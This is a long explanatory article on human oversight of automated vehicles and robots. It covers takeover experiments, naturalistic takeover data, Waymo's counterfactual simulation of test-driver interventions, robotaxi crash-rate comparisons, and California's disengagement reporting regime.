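Takeover time also doesn't measure safety, because it ends at the driver's first action. A hard, panicked swerve after 0.9 seconds would count as a fast takeover. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing more to prevent a collision. It also cites researchers who recommend that the car stop automatically, without asking for help, in situations where drivers almost never regain stable control.

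### Watching the hazard and hitting it

Measures that improve reaction time assume that drivers will act once they see the danger. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The main result concerns 76 drivers who supervised a highly reliable assistance system for 30 minutes. The experimenters had told the drivers what the system could not do and that they were responsible for supervising it, and gave reminders to those whose attention wandered.

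After the 30 uneventful minutes, the car in front moved out of the lane and revealed an object directly ahead, which was a stationary car for some drivers and a garbage bag for others. The assistance system did not avoid it, so the driver had to brake or steer.

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed while looking at the object. The Tempe test driver, by contrast, had been looking away from the road. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but did not prevent these crashes.

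Victor and colleagues attribute this to mismatched expectations. The drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act. The car had handled everything in front of it for half an hour, and they apparently expected it to handle this too. On this account, engagement depends on what drivers are thinking as well as on where their eyes and hands are. A camera that tracks gaze would have rated most of the drivers who crashed as attentive.

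A driver might reasonably decide that a garbage bag isn't worth an emergency manoeuvre, but that can't explain hitting a stationary car. Later analysis of the same 76 drivers found that the car provoked an earlier surprise reaction than the bag did, and that those who crashed were generally later at every step of the response. Some of them never put their hands on the wheel. Whether drivers had been required to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to how they responded to the object. All the drivers who crashed had high trust in the system.

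*Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) examined the whole drive for 54 of the participants and linked crashing to three patterns of behaviour before the hazard appeared. It aimed to develop an algorithm that could identify drivers likely to crash. This use of driver monitoring is more promising than checking for hands on the wheel, but researchers would have to test any such algorithm on drivers whose data they hadn't used to build it.

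With only 76 drivers, the true crash rate in this situation could plausibly lie anywhere between about 19% and 39%. That rate applies only to encounters with a hidden stationary object, which are rare in assisted driving. Drivers on a test track may also assume that the organisers would not let them get hurt, which could make them slower to act. But whatever the exact rate, the important finding is that some drivers who met every visible requirement of a good supervisor still failed to intervene in time.

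In related experiments, a more capable system asked drivers to take over before the same event, and this reduced crashes. Drivers presumably understood from the request that they now had to deal with the problem. But a car can make such a request only if it has detected that something is wrong, and the system in the main experiments gave no sign that it had.

### Takeovers on ordinary roads

In experiments like these, researchers stage the hazard. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, instead collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 people during their normal driving. Their dataset, ADAS-TO, covers Level 2 driver assistance in 99 car models, mostly in North America. The recordings come from computers running openpilot, an assistance system that owners can add to their cars. In about a third of the clips, openpilot was controlling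 the car, and in the rest it only recorded what the factory system did.

Each clip lasts 20 seconds and is centered on the moment the assistance switched off. Many takeovers were routine, because the driver wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light. Wang and Zhou watched the videos, excluded these takeovers and kept 6,206 in which the car was staying in its lane or following another vehicle.

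In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to do so before the system switched off. The median gap between the driver's action and the switch-off was only 0.08 seconds, so the percentage is weak evidence of foresight. Pressing the brake commonly switches the system off, so braking naturally comes first. The percentage therefore partly reflects how each car's software responds to its pedals and wheel.

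Wang and Zhou measured safety margins by time to collision, the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. A car 40 metres behind a lorry and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of four seconds. In 2,031 takeovers the car was still closing on the vehicle in front when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before.

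One could conclude that drivers make things worse by taking over, but the data don't support this. Drivers tend to step in when a gap is already closing, and brakes need time to reverse that. Let *s* be the gap, *c* the closing speed and *b* the rate at which braking reduces the closing speed. Time to collision then changes at the rate:

−1 + *s* · *b* / *c*²

With no braking, *b* is zero and the driver loses one second of margin every second. The margin starts to grow only when *b* exceeds *c*²/*s*, which behind the lorry is 10²/40, or 2.5 metres per second squared. A driver who is still pressing the pedal harder and has reached half that deceleration is responding correctly, but her margin is still shrinking by half a second every second. Wang and Zhou found that in takeovers with braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off, which fits this explanation.

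The comparison is also biased towards a bad result. If a gap has been closing steadily, the margin is usually smallest at the end of the five seconds before the takeover, so it has to shrink only slightly more for the takeover to count among the 78.5%. The researchers estimate that about three quarters of these conflicts had resolved within five seconds, meaning that the margin had recovered to its earlier level or the car had stopped closing in.

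Most importantly, the recordings can't show what would have happened if the driver had left the system on, as Wang and Zhou say plainly.

Their data contain some evidence about why drivers take over. They built a model of human braking from what drivers did after takeovers, then applied it to the seconds before. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead faster than the model would have. The effect was real but small. Adding this measure to a model that already used the current approach raised its score for telling takeovers from non-takeovers only from 0.756 to 0.765, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

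Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 takeovers that showed signs of danger, such as very hard braking. In 323 of them, the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path, and in 97 of those, that vehicle was clear on the video but missing, late or inconsistent in the recorded sensor data. These cases resemble the staged hazard on the test track, except that the drivers acted. The recordings don't show which component was at fault. Because the researchers chose these takeovers for their signs of danger, the figures can't be used to estimate how common such failures are.

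Tesla drivers interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* said they had turned the system off by accident, in one case while moving the wheel to prove that their hands were on it. Such switch-offs are not corrections, and ADAS-TO probably contains some too. A more serious problem is that ADAS-TO only has clips in which the system switched off, so it might have no record of a driver who watched the car do something dangerous and never reacted.

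### Whether the person's correction is better

In a simulator, researchers can compare a person's correction directly with what the machine would have done. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) asked eight people with experience of remote-controlled robots to supervise a simulated robot arm as it learned to handle objects. The participants could take control with a special mouse whenever they thought the arm was failing or making too little progress.

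For each task, the researchers had separately trained a reference controller that could estimate how soon the robot would finish after taking any action in any situation. By this measure, the human's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant.

Whole stretches of human control looked no better. In 30.1% of them, the robot ended up further from its goal than it was when the person took over. The average human action during a correction implied about 3.2 times as many remaining steps as the best available action, compared with 1.9 times when people demonstrated a task. Correcting a robot's half-finished movement may be harder than doing the whole task oneself, which is roughly what Bainbridge would have predicted.

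These figures may understate how well people did. The reference controller had learned one good way to do each task, so a person who grasped the object from the other side might score badly even if that grasp worked. The mouse could move the robot's hand but not rotate it, which may have made people clumsier. Other conditions favored the humans, because the robot was still learning and so was easier to improve on than a finished product would be, and these supervisors knew how to control robots.

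Teegavarapu and colleagues also found that their supervisors rarely reacted to a single bad action, but stepped in when the robot's progress had stalled or reversed over several steps. This is a good rule for a car stuck behind a double-parked van, where waiting does not make things worse, but a poor one for a car approaching a broken-down trailer, because the car keeps making progress until it crashes.

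Experience changes both the timing and the quality of interventions. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people supervise a simulated tracked robot exploring tunnels on its own. Eleven were novices, eleven had some background in robotics or AI, and five were experienced. Each person watched four missions and could intervene once in each by setting a point for the robot to drive to. Everyone saw the same recording until they stepped in. The researchers then simulated the result of the instruction and compared the area the robot explored with the area it covered when left alone.

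Novices intervened significantly earlier than the others, often as soon as the robot stopped or came close to a wall. More experienced people gave it time to free itself. Overall, intermediate and experienced supervisors did better than the robot alone, while the difference between novices and the robot alone was not statistically significant. Some novices made the robot do worse.

Confidence was a poor guide to ability. On a ten-point scale, novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 on average and the experienced group at 6.8, while the intermediate group, who did much better than the novices, averaged 4.2. Only 19 of the 27 people answered this question, but the result counts against rules that rely on operators to judge their own competence. California lets companies certify their own remote assistants, so the company makes that judgement.

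In one of the four missions, the robot did better alone than with human supervisors. It had no serious trouble until near the end, when it turned back into a long tunnel it had already explored instead of taking a shorter, unexplored one. Few participants noticed, and those who had already intervened could not do so again. The limit of one intervention probably made people do worse here than they would in practice.

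The experienced group had only five members, and the statistical analysis seems to treat each person's four missions as coming from four different people, which would make the differences between groups look more certain than they are. The ordering of the groups is plausible, but the size of the gaps is uncertain. Most participants, especially the novices, said they would prefer the robot to ask for help. Jiang and colleagues suggest that robots prompt novices more and interrupt experts less. Like the takeover request on the test track, such a prompt works only if the robot detects that it is in difficulty, and the robot that turned back into the old tunnel showed no sign of having detected a problem.

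### What each kind of evidence can establish

Simulators are the best tool for finding causes, because researchers can change one thing, such as the sound of an alert, and keep the rest the same, or run the same mission with and without the human. They are less reliable for exact numbers, because a driver who can't be hurt may feel little urgency. Zhang and colleagues think simulator results may show the direction of an effect correctly even when the times are wrong. For example, the finding that phones slow people down should hold on the road, but the figure of 2.71 seconds may not.

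A test track adds a real car and an object that the driver can hit. A single well-designed experiment there is enough to prove that a failure is possible, as the 21 crashes did. But each driver can be surprised only once, so samples stay small, and the experimenters choose the hazard. Track tests can't show how often ordinary drivers meet such a hazard or how often they miss it.

Only road recordings can show what people do when no experimenter has arranged the situation, such as when a commuter is tired, a driver nudges the controls by accident or a lorry brakes without warning. ADAS-TO also has 364 drivers, far more than most experiments. However, its drivers were willing to install recording equipment and share their data, and some contributed many more clips than others.

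None of these studies measures how many of a machine's mistakes its supervisor catches on real roads. That would require a way to find the mistakes the driver let pass, a reconstruction of what the car would have done without each takeover, and continuous recordings that include the hours when nobody touched the controls. Individual researchers rarely have such data, but companies that test automated vehicles record entire trips and own the software needed for the reconstruction.

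## How developers test driving and learn from interventions

In 2020 Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, published estimates of what its cars would have done during a year of test driving if nobody had taken over. Its robotaxis now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, and the company relies mainly on their crash rate as public evidence of safety.

### What each stage of testing is for

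In a simulation, the driving software runs on a computer and responds to imaginary traffic. Engineers can put it through thousands of situations that would be slow or dangerous to stage with real cars, such as a cyclist swerving into its path. Waymo (2020) reported simulating millions of miles a day. It took some scenarios from its own road recordings, based others on crash databases and wrote the rest from scratch.

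A simulator can model the car itself inaccurately. If the simulated brakes grip better than the real ones, the software will seem to avoid crashes that would happen on the road. On a closed course, a private test track, engineers can brake the real car hard and check whether the simulated one behaves the same way. They can also stage emergencies there with real sensors and without endangering the public.

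Public roads expose the software to dangers that nobody thought to simulate. When Waymo moved into a new area, its staff first drove the cars by hand, then switched on the automated driving system with a test driver in the seat. Road testing is slow and expensive, and the most useful events are rare, but it also lets engineers check the simulator against real traffic.

Only the driverless stage shows how the system copes with its own faults when nobody can take over. The California State Assembly's hearing paper describes a test car run by Pony.ai, another robotaxi developer, that hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. A diagnostic program had apparently misread a tiny rounding discrepancy as an error in the car's location, and the driving system shut down. The car hit the sign within 2.5 seconds. California's DMV revoked the company's permit and required a safety driver when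 it reinstated it. A safety driver might not have prevented this crash, because a first response after 1.62 seconds, the average that Zhang and colleagues estimate for supervising drivers, would have left less than a second to steer clear.

### The test driver's job

Waymo's early tests relied on human intervention for safety, and those tests convinced the company to aim for Level 4 instead, though it still needed test drivers to get there. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, reported that the company chose people with good driving records, trained them in defensive driving, fatigue and the particular vehicle, restricted their phone use and monitored them continually for drowsiness. Trent Victor, one of the paper's authors, had led the test-track study in which 28% of supervising drivers hit an object they were looking at. Schwall and colleagues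 expected Waymo's test drivers to avoid collisions better than ordinary drivers do, because watching is their whole job, but they did not measure this.

Developers don't always employ their test drivers themselves. Transdev, a contractor, has managed Waymo's. Companies have also been careless in choosing drivers, and the DMV once suspended Pony.ai's permit for using people with safety violations.

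Waymo's test drivers had to be ready to take over in a "safety-related conflict", which roughly means the car and another road user might be about to collide. Waymo did not publish a threshold, such as a distance or a number of seconds. Any threshold would be hard to apply, because the test driver has to decide whether to take over before she can tell whether the software will react.

Inagaki and Sheridan's reasoning about when a machine should act for a person also applies to when a person should take over from a machine. A test driver who takes over needlessly loses almost nothing, perhaps a few seconds of ordinary driving. If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a needless takeover, she should take over whenever she thinks the chance of a crash is above about 0.1%. Doing her job properly would then mean hundreds of needless takeovers for every crash she prevented.

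Some companies have put a second employee in the car, usually to call out hazards and record events so that the test driver can keep watching the road. Uber cut its crews from two people to one in late 2017, then returned to two when it resumed testing after the fatal crash in Tempe. The second person adds a lot to the cost of each mile, and two people watching the same road may each rely on the other to notice hazards.

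### From a takeover to a stored test

Schwall and colleagues describe four very similar events. A Waymo car is slowing to turn right with its indicator on. A driver behind tries to squeeze past on the right, and the test driver takes over.

The car records its position, speed and acceleration, along with everything its sensors detect. Staff then have to work out whether the takeover matters. Only a tiny fraction of Waymo's disengagements were related to safety, and the company checked each one for a possible collision or near miss. Engineers do this by loading the recorded moment into a simulator and letting the software continue driving. In four cases, the simulated car kept turning and hit a car that was passing it.

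Engineers can now change the software and run the same few seconds again to see whether the new version waits. They also add the event to a library of scenarios and test every later version against it. Otherwise a change meant to make the car less timid at junctions could bring back the old mistake without anyone noticing.

Passing a stored test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the engineers may have fixed that exact event without fixing others like it. Schwall and colleagues therefore simulated each disengagement from 2019 with the software that had been in the car that day. They explained that using the newest version would have been misleading because developers had already used those disengagements to improve it.

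### Simulating what would have happened

The analysis covered 6.1 million miles with test drivers in 2019 and 65,000 driverless miles between January 2019 and September 2020. All the driving was around Phoenix, on roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph. Waymo did not run driverless cars in heavy rain or dust storms.

Schwall and colleagues explain the method with an invented case. The car detects a pedestrian near a crossing and begins to slow. The test driver decides the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and returns to the original speed. The simulation restarts the software just before the takeover, and the simulated car slows sharply. The next step is to compare its path with the recorded paths of everyone nearby. The driver behind never had to brake in reality, so his recorded car appears to run into the back of the simulated one.

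That overlap doesn't prove there would have been a collision, because a real driver would probably have noticed the car in front slowing down. The researchers replaced his recorded path with a model of how people respond, including a delay before they react and limits on how hard they can brake or swerve. If the paths still overlapped, they counted a contact and estimated its severity from the speed and angle of the impact.

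In total they counted 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated:

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning vehicles | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist bumps into the stopped car | 1 | 2 |
| Other vehicle reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

None of the 47 events was likely to cause severe injuries. Eight were serious enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, and in all eight another driver had broken a traffic rule or made some other error.

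More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. Since 29 did, there must have been at least 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles on average. Many were routine, and most of the rest were probably minor precautions that a test driver should take. A company's annual total of disengagements is therefore a poor measure of how many crashes its test drivers prevented.

The data can also be used to estimate the share of a system's collisions that a supervisor prevents, which the studies of ordinary drivers could not show. Of the 29 simulated contacts, 27 never happened in reality, and the other two were less severe after the test driver took over. There were 19 real contacts in the miles with a test driver, and there would have been 46 without one, so the test drivers prevented about 59%. They prevented most of the contacts with crossing vehicles, which they could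 see coming, but very few of the rear-end ones, because a driver can do little when, for example, someone runs into a car waiting at a red light.

This figure is not quite the *d* of the break-even rule, because other people's mistakes caused most of the contacts and Waymo's test drivers were better prepared than the owner of a car with driver assistance. Schwall and colleagues also don't report whether any of the real contacts followed a takeover that the software didn't need, so nobody can calculate the harm that the test drivers added.

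### How much depends on the other driver

Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) brakes to a stop at 6 metres per second squared, with another car 15 metres behind it at the same speed. If the following driver brakes equally hard, the outcome depends only on how long he takes to react. With a reaction time of 0.9 seconds, he stops 1.5 metres short. With 1.1 seconds, he hits the car in front at about 15 km/h. Changing the model's assumed reaction time by 0.2 seconds can therefore change whether the takeover counts as having prevented a crash, and real drivers' reaction times vary by far more than that.

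Waymo's published results used a model that gives one fixed reaction for each situation. Schwall and colleagues suggest that assigning probabilities would be better. If 30% of drivers would take more than a second to react, the event would count as 0.3 of a collision. They also warn that some of the simulated collisions might never have happened, and that some disengagements counted as harmless might have ended badly if the other driver had been distracted. The second kind of error is harder to detect because the researchers applied the reaction model only where the paths already overlapped, so it could remove a contact from the count but not add one.

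In one of the simulated events, a car came towards the Waymo late at night on the wrong side of the road. In the simulation, the Waymo stopped in its lane and the other car hit it at 29 mph. The researchers assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or exhausted and would not have swerved. That assumption seems reasonable, but the cars would not have collided if the driver had swerved.

The absence of severe crashes is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Waymo now estimates that human drivers in Phoenix have 0.10 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. At that rate, they would have about 0.6 such crashes in 6.1 million miles, so average human drivers would probably have had none either. Schwall and colleagues say the mileage was too small to draw conclusions about severe crashes.

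### Crash rates without a test driver

Waymo had driven 74,000 driverless miles by September 2020. By the end of June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. With no test driver to step in, developers can see whether a crash happens instead of simulating what would have happened without the intervention.

Waymo compares the crashes it must report to the federal government with police records of human crashes on similar roads in the same counties. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury crash rate, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, Waymo's injury crash rate would be about 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower.

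For the independent study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 automated-vehicle crashes for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% of the crashes to the police, and 64 of those crashes involved a driverless Waymo.

| Source | Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
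|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | Serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | Any injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |

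The two sources report very similar reductions in injury crashes, but both of Waymo's underlying rates are about two and a half times as high as those of Teoh and colleagues. The gap is widest in San Francisco, where Waymo puts the human injury rate at 6.71 and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and did not correct for unreported crashes, whereas Waymo weighted its figure towards the streets its cars use. The similarity of the percentages is therefore partly coincidence, but the reduction is large under either method, both in San Francisco and overall.

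The results for single cities are less certain. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but they had only two Waymo crashes to count.

The pattern of crashes has changed little since the test drivers left. Waymo reports that its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers do, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. Understanding AI titled its article on 78 of the more serious crash reports *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*.

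### Objections to the comparison

Average human drivers include drunk and distracted people and people in old cars. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that comparing Waymo with these drivers mostly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for the general driving population, and 90% fewer than for people driving the latest generation of cars. Better equipment in the human cars therefore explains little of the gap. Sober and attentive drivers would be a tougher comparison, but nobody records how many miles they drive. Teoh and colleagues say that crashing less often than humans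 doesn't make a system safe.

Robotaxis also spend much of their time empty. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved a car with nobody in it. Having no occupants to injure lowers the injury rate even if the car drives no better. But empty cars can't explain why there are fewer crashes of all kinds, or why Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians.

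The evidence is weakest on deaths. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, points out that Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, without being directly responsible for either. That is one per 64 million miles, compared with about one death per 80 million for American drivers. Two crashes are far too few to show which rate is lower, because chance alone could produce that count if the true rate were anywhere from about 15% to 450% of the human average. The safety researcher Koopman estimates that a clear comparison would take around 2 billion miles, and Victor agrees that the mileage is still too low.

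*We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, in The Argument, replies that Waymo's cars put people in danger 80% to 90% less often on a wide range of measures. That seems right for injuries. Zipper's title is a fair summary only of what we know about deaths.

Serious injuries lie between the two. Waymo's 95% reduction implies about three serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo counts an injury as serious only if a police report recorded it as incapacitating or fatal, and a different definition could change such a small number a great deal. This may matter in a dispute that Miller (2026) describes. The group Impact NYC reported that Waymo had fewer injury crashes than New York's existing for-hire fleet but a significantly higher rate of crashes with a serious injury or death, a claim that Miller rejects.

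Waymo's comparison with human drivers includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo vehicle, because police records count human drivers' crashes the same way. In one crash that Understanding AI examined, an SUV tried to get around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. If nothing touched the Waymo, that crash isn't in Waymo's figures.

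Koopman also objects that a software update can change how every car drives overnight, so developers should "reset the odometer" after a major one. Waymo's fleet is large enough to do that for injuries. The company added about 50 million miles between its last two reports, and human drivers would have had nearly 190 injury crashes over that distance, so a serious deterioration would show up within months. A change in the rate of deaths would take far longer to detect.

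Crash rates also measure the car and its remote staff together. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor whom Zipper quotes, argues that no claim about safety is complete without an account of the staff's help. The method works only for Waymo, because other companies publish little or nothing about their driverless mileage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that the current system of data collection "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion.

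### Deciding to remove the test driver

Crash rates come too late to help a company decide whether to send out its first driverless car, and Waymo says it does not use them for that decision. Each new release of its software must meet internal approval guidelines, and a separate safety case must show that the whole process leaves no unreasonable risk.

Waymo described the main criteria in 2020. For each combination of area, vehicle and software, it predicted how often the cars would crash at each level of severity and set limits on those rates, giving the most weight to the worst crashes. It also checked whether the cars finished their trips and obeyed traffic law. In simulated emergencies, it compared the software with a model of a human driver. The model now represents a driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the danger, a much higher standard than the average driver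 in the crash comparison.

Waymo also had to replace what the test driver did when something broke. It fitted spare steering and braking systems and a second computer that can stop the car if the main one fails. It started driverless service in a small area with few cars, and let engineers on call around the clock restrict the fleet. But it has not published its limits on crash rates, so outsiders can't check whether they are strict enough or whether a particular release met them.

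Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, has used a different measure in its reports to shareholders. Its Autonomy Performance Indicator is the share of commercially representative miles that its trucks drive without needing help on the spot. Miles on which remote staff gave advice count as successes, as do those on which a test driver took over but Aurora's later analysis, which includes simulation, finds that the truck didn't need help. A truck stranded on the hard shoulder would lower this score but would not appear in Waymo's count of contacts, since Waymo tracked unfinished trips separately. Under both methods, the company uses its own simulator to help decide which interventions mattered.

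Until April 2026, California did not require a company to get its permits in stages. Now a company must test a light vehicle for 50,000 miles with a test driver before it can get a permit for driverless testing or commercial service. The requirement is 10,000 miles for vehicles that travel at less than 25 mph. Heavy trucks must complete 500,000 miles with a test driver, then another 500,000 without one before commercial service, and at least 100,000 of each 500,000 miles must be in California.

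The 50,000 miles required for a light vehicle is very little. Waymo drove more than 120 times as far with test drivers in Phoenix in 2019 alone. Waymo's figure for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 0.19 over the required distance. A system ten times as dangerous would average 1.9 and still have a 15% chance of finishing without one. Its actual chances would be better, since the test driver is there to prevent those crashes. The rule guarantees that a company has some practice on public roads before it removes the test driver, but the DMV needs other evidence that the system is safe.

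## California's public record of disengagements

Waymo chose to publish its analysis of what its test drivers had prevented, but from 2014 until April 2026 California required any company with a permit to test automated vehicles on the state's public roads to report its disengagements every year. The DMV published the reports. Claims Journal (2020) called the figures a selective snapshot of companies' progress, but also the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public.

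### What companies had to report

Each reporting year ran from 1 December to 30 November, and reports were due on 1 January. CollisionWeek's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Reported Nearly 2 Million Test Miles* (2021) explains that a new permit holder's first report ran to 30 November of the following year, so it could cover almost two years. The DMV suspended the permits of companies that didn't file, including Pegasus Technology Holdings, which The Robot Report says missed the 2023 report.

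The rule required reports of only some deactivations of the automated mode. A test driver who switched it off to park for lunch, for example, did not have to report doing so. Under the definition quoted in the California State Assembly briefing, a deactivation in a car with a test driver counted as a disengagement if a failure of the technology caused it, or if "the safe operation of the vehicle" required the driver to take immediate manual control. In a driverless car, a deactivation counted if the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required it.

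The rule is hard to apply when a test driver takes over because she doubts that the car will brake. Whether safety "required" her to act depends on what the car was about to do, and only the company could investigate that, using counterfactual simulation or its engineers' judgement. The companies that the rule was meant to hold to account therefore partly determined their own disengagement counts.

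The record also excluded a lot of driving. Companies did not have to report on test tracks, simulations, testing in other states or systems below Level 3, such as driver assistance. They also did not have to report disengagements under a deployment permit, which allows a commercial service. Nobody had such a permit in 2014, so this exclusion mattered little then. But according to the Assembly briefing, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025. All companies together reported about 23 million test miles for the three years to November 2025, so most of Waymo's driving was outside the record.

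In 2024 California's legislature passed *CA AB3061* (LegiScan), which would have required companies to report disengagements during both testing and deployment. The governor vetoed the bill.

### What an entry contained

*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) lists what the companies supplied: the identity of each test vehicle, its mileage for each month, and the date, place and cause of each disengagement. The following entry is invented, but it contains the same kind of information:

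| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 12 March |
| Vehicle | Test car 17 |
| Place | City street |
| Who started it | Test driver |
| Cause | Software planned a path too close to a parked van |

A reader can't tell from this how fast the car was going, how close it came to the van or whether it would have hit the van. The company's engineers probably know from the car's recordings. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes the same point about the real data, noting that outsiders can't identify a failure's underlying cause from the published reports but someone with the vehicle's logs could.

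### The last report and the trend

The DMV published the final set of reports on 20 February 2026. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) puts the total from December 2024 to November 2025 at more than 9 million miles, and the Assembly briefing adds that 4.19 million of those were driverless. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, took the figures for three companies from the state's data in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*:

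| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Zoox is Amazon's robotaxi company, and Nuro develops driving software for robotaxis that Uber plans to offer. The three mileages add up to 4.7 million. Adding the driverless miles gives nearly the whole total, so the table appears to cover only testing with a person in the driver's seat.

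Testing grew over the life of the rule, though not steadily. *Safety Challenges and Analysis of Autonomous Electric Vehicle Development* (2023) reports 3.7 million test miles in the four years to November 2018. Companies drove just under 2 million miles in 2020 alone and more than 9 million in 2023. Mileage halved to 4.5 million in 2024, according to SCVNews, then doubled in 2025. Part of the drop probably came from Cruise, which lost its permit to run driverless cars in late 2023.

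Disengagements became rarer at first. The lowest rate listed in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* fell from one every 5,100 miles in 2016 to one every 13,200 in 2019. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) shows Waymo going from 5,600 miles per disengagement to 11,000 in a single year. Waymo reached 29,945 by 2020, according to *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021). Zoox's rate fell even more, from about 0.6 per thousand miles between December 2017 and November 2019 to less than a thirtieth of that in 2025.

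Waymo's 2025 figure of 19,234, however, is more than a third below its 2020 figure. Waymo was removing its test drivers during those years, and the drop probably reflects a change in which miles were still supervised rather than worse cars. Once a car can manage a district alone, the company has less reason to pay someone to sit in it there, and the remaining supervised miles are in new areas, on new kinds of road, or with new software and vehicles. If so, a company's score can fall because its technology has improved.

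Nuro's miles per disengagement fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Consumer Watchdog treated the drop as evidence that the company wasn't ready to carry passengers. That may be right, but Nuro was also preparing a new robotaxi during that period, and the published rates don't show whether its software got worse or its testing got harder.

### What researchers extracted

Researchers relied heavily on the reports because they had little other public data on failures. HASS COE's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024), which the US transport department hosts, analysed the reports as the first part of an effort to define the crash problem of automated vehicles.

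*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) reviews studies that distinguished between disengagements started by the system, those started by the test driver, and deliberate tests in which engineers introduced a fault. Vinayak Dixit and two colleagues found in 2016 that the monthly numbers of system-started and driver-started disengagements rose and fell together. The review takes this as a sign that test drivers trusted the cars to handle risks. A simpler explanation is that both numbers rise in months when the cars drive more.

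The same caution applies to a finding that companies with more miles had more disengagements in total, because running totals can only increase and so will almost always appear related. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out an apparent conflict between that kind of result and a later survey in which system-started disengagements became less frequent with experience. The two results are compatible because a company's total can keep growing while its rate per mile falls.

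From 2015 to 2017 the reports also included reaction times, which the DMV defined as the time between the alert about a technology failure and the driver taking manual control. Dixit and his colleagues put the average at 0.83 seconds, about half the 1.62 seconds that Zhang and colleagues estimated for supervising drivers in experiments. Test drivers should be faster because they are trained for the job and expect failures. But the definition covers only cases in which the car gives an alert, so it excludes the delay of a driver who has to notice for herself that the car hasn't detected a trailer.

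Causes were harder to study because the DMV never gave companies a list of categories to choose from, so each research team invented its own. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* describes one survey that attributed disengagements mainly to discrepancies in perception (detecting what is around the car), localisation (working out where the car is), mapping, planning and control. A study of the reports from 2017 to 2021 instead sorted the causes into human error, system failure, surrounding vehicles and the road. These schemes overlap, since a badly parked lorry that the software misjudges is both a surrounding vehicle and a planning problem, so nobody can combine the results of such studies into a ranking of causes.

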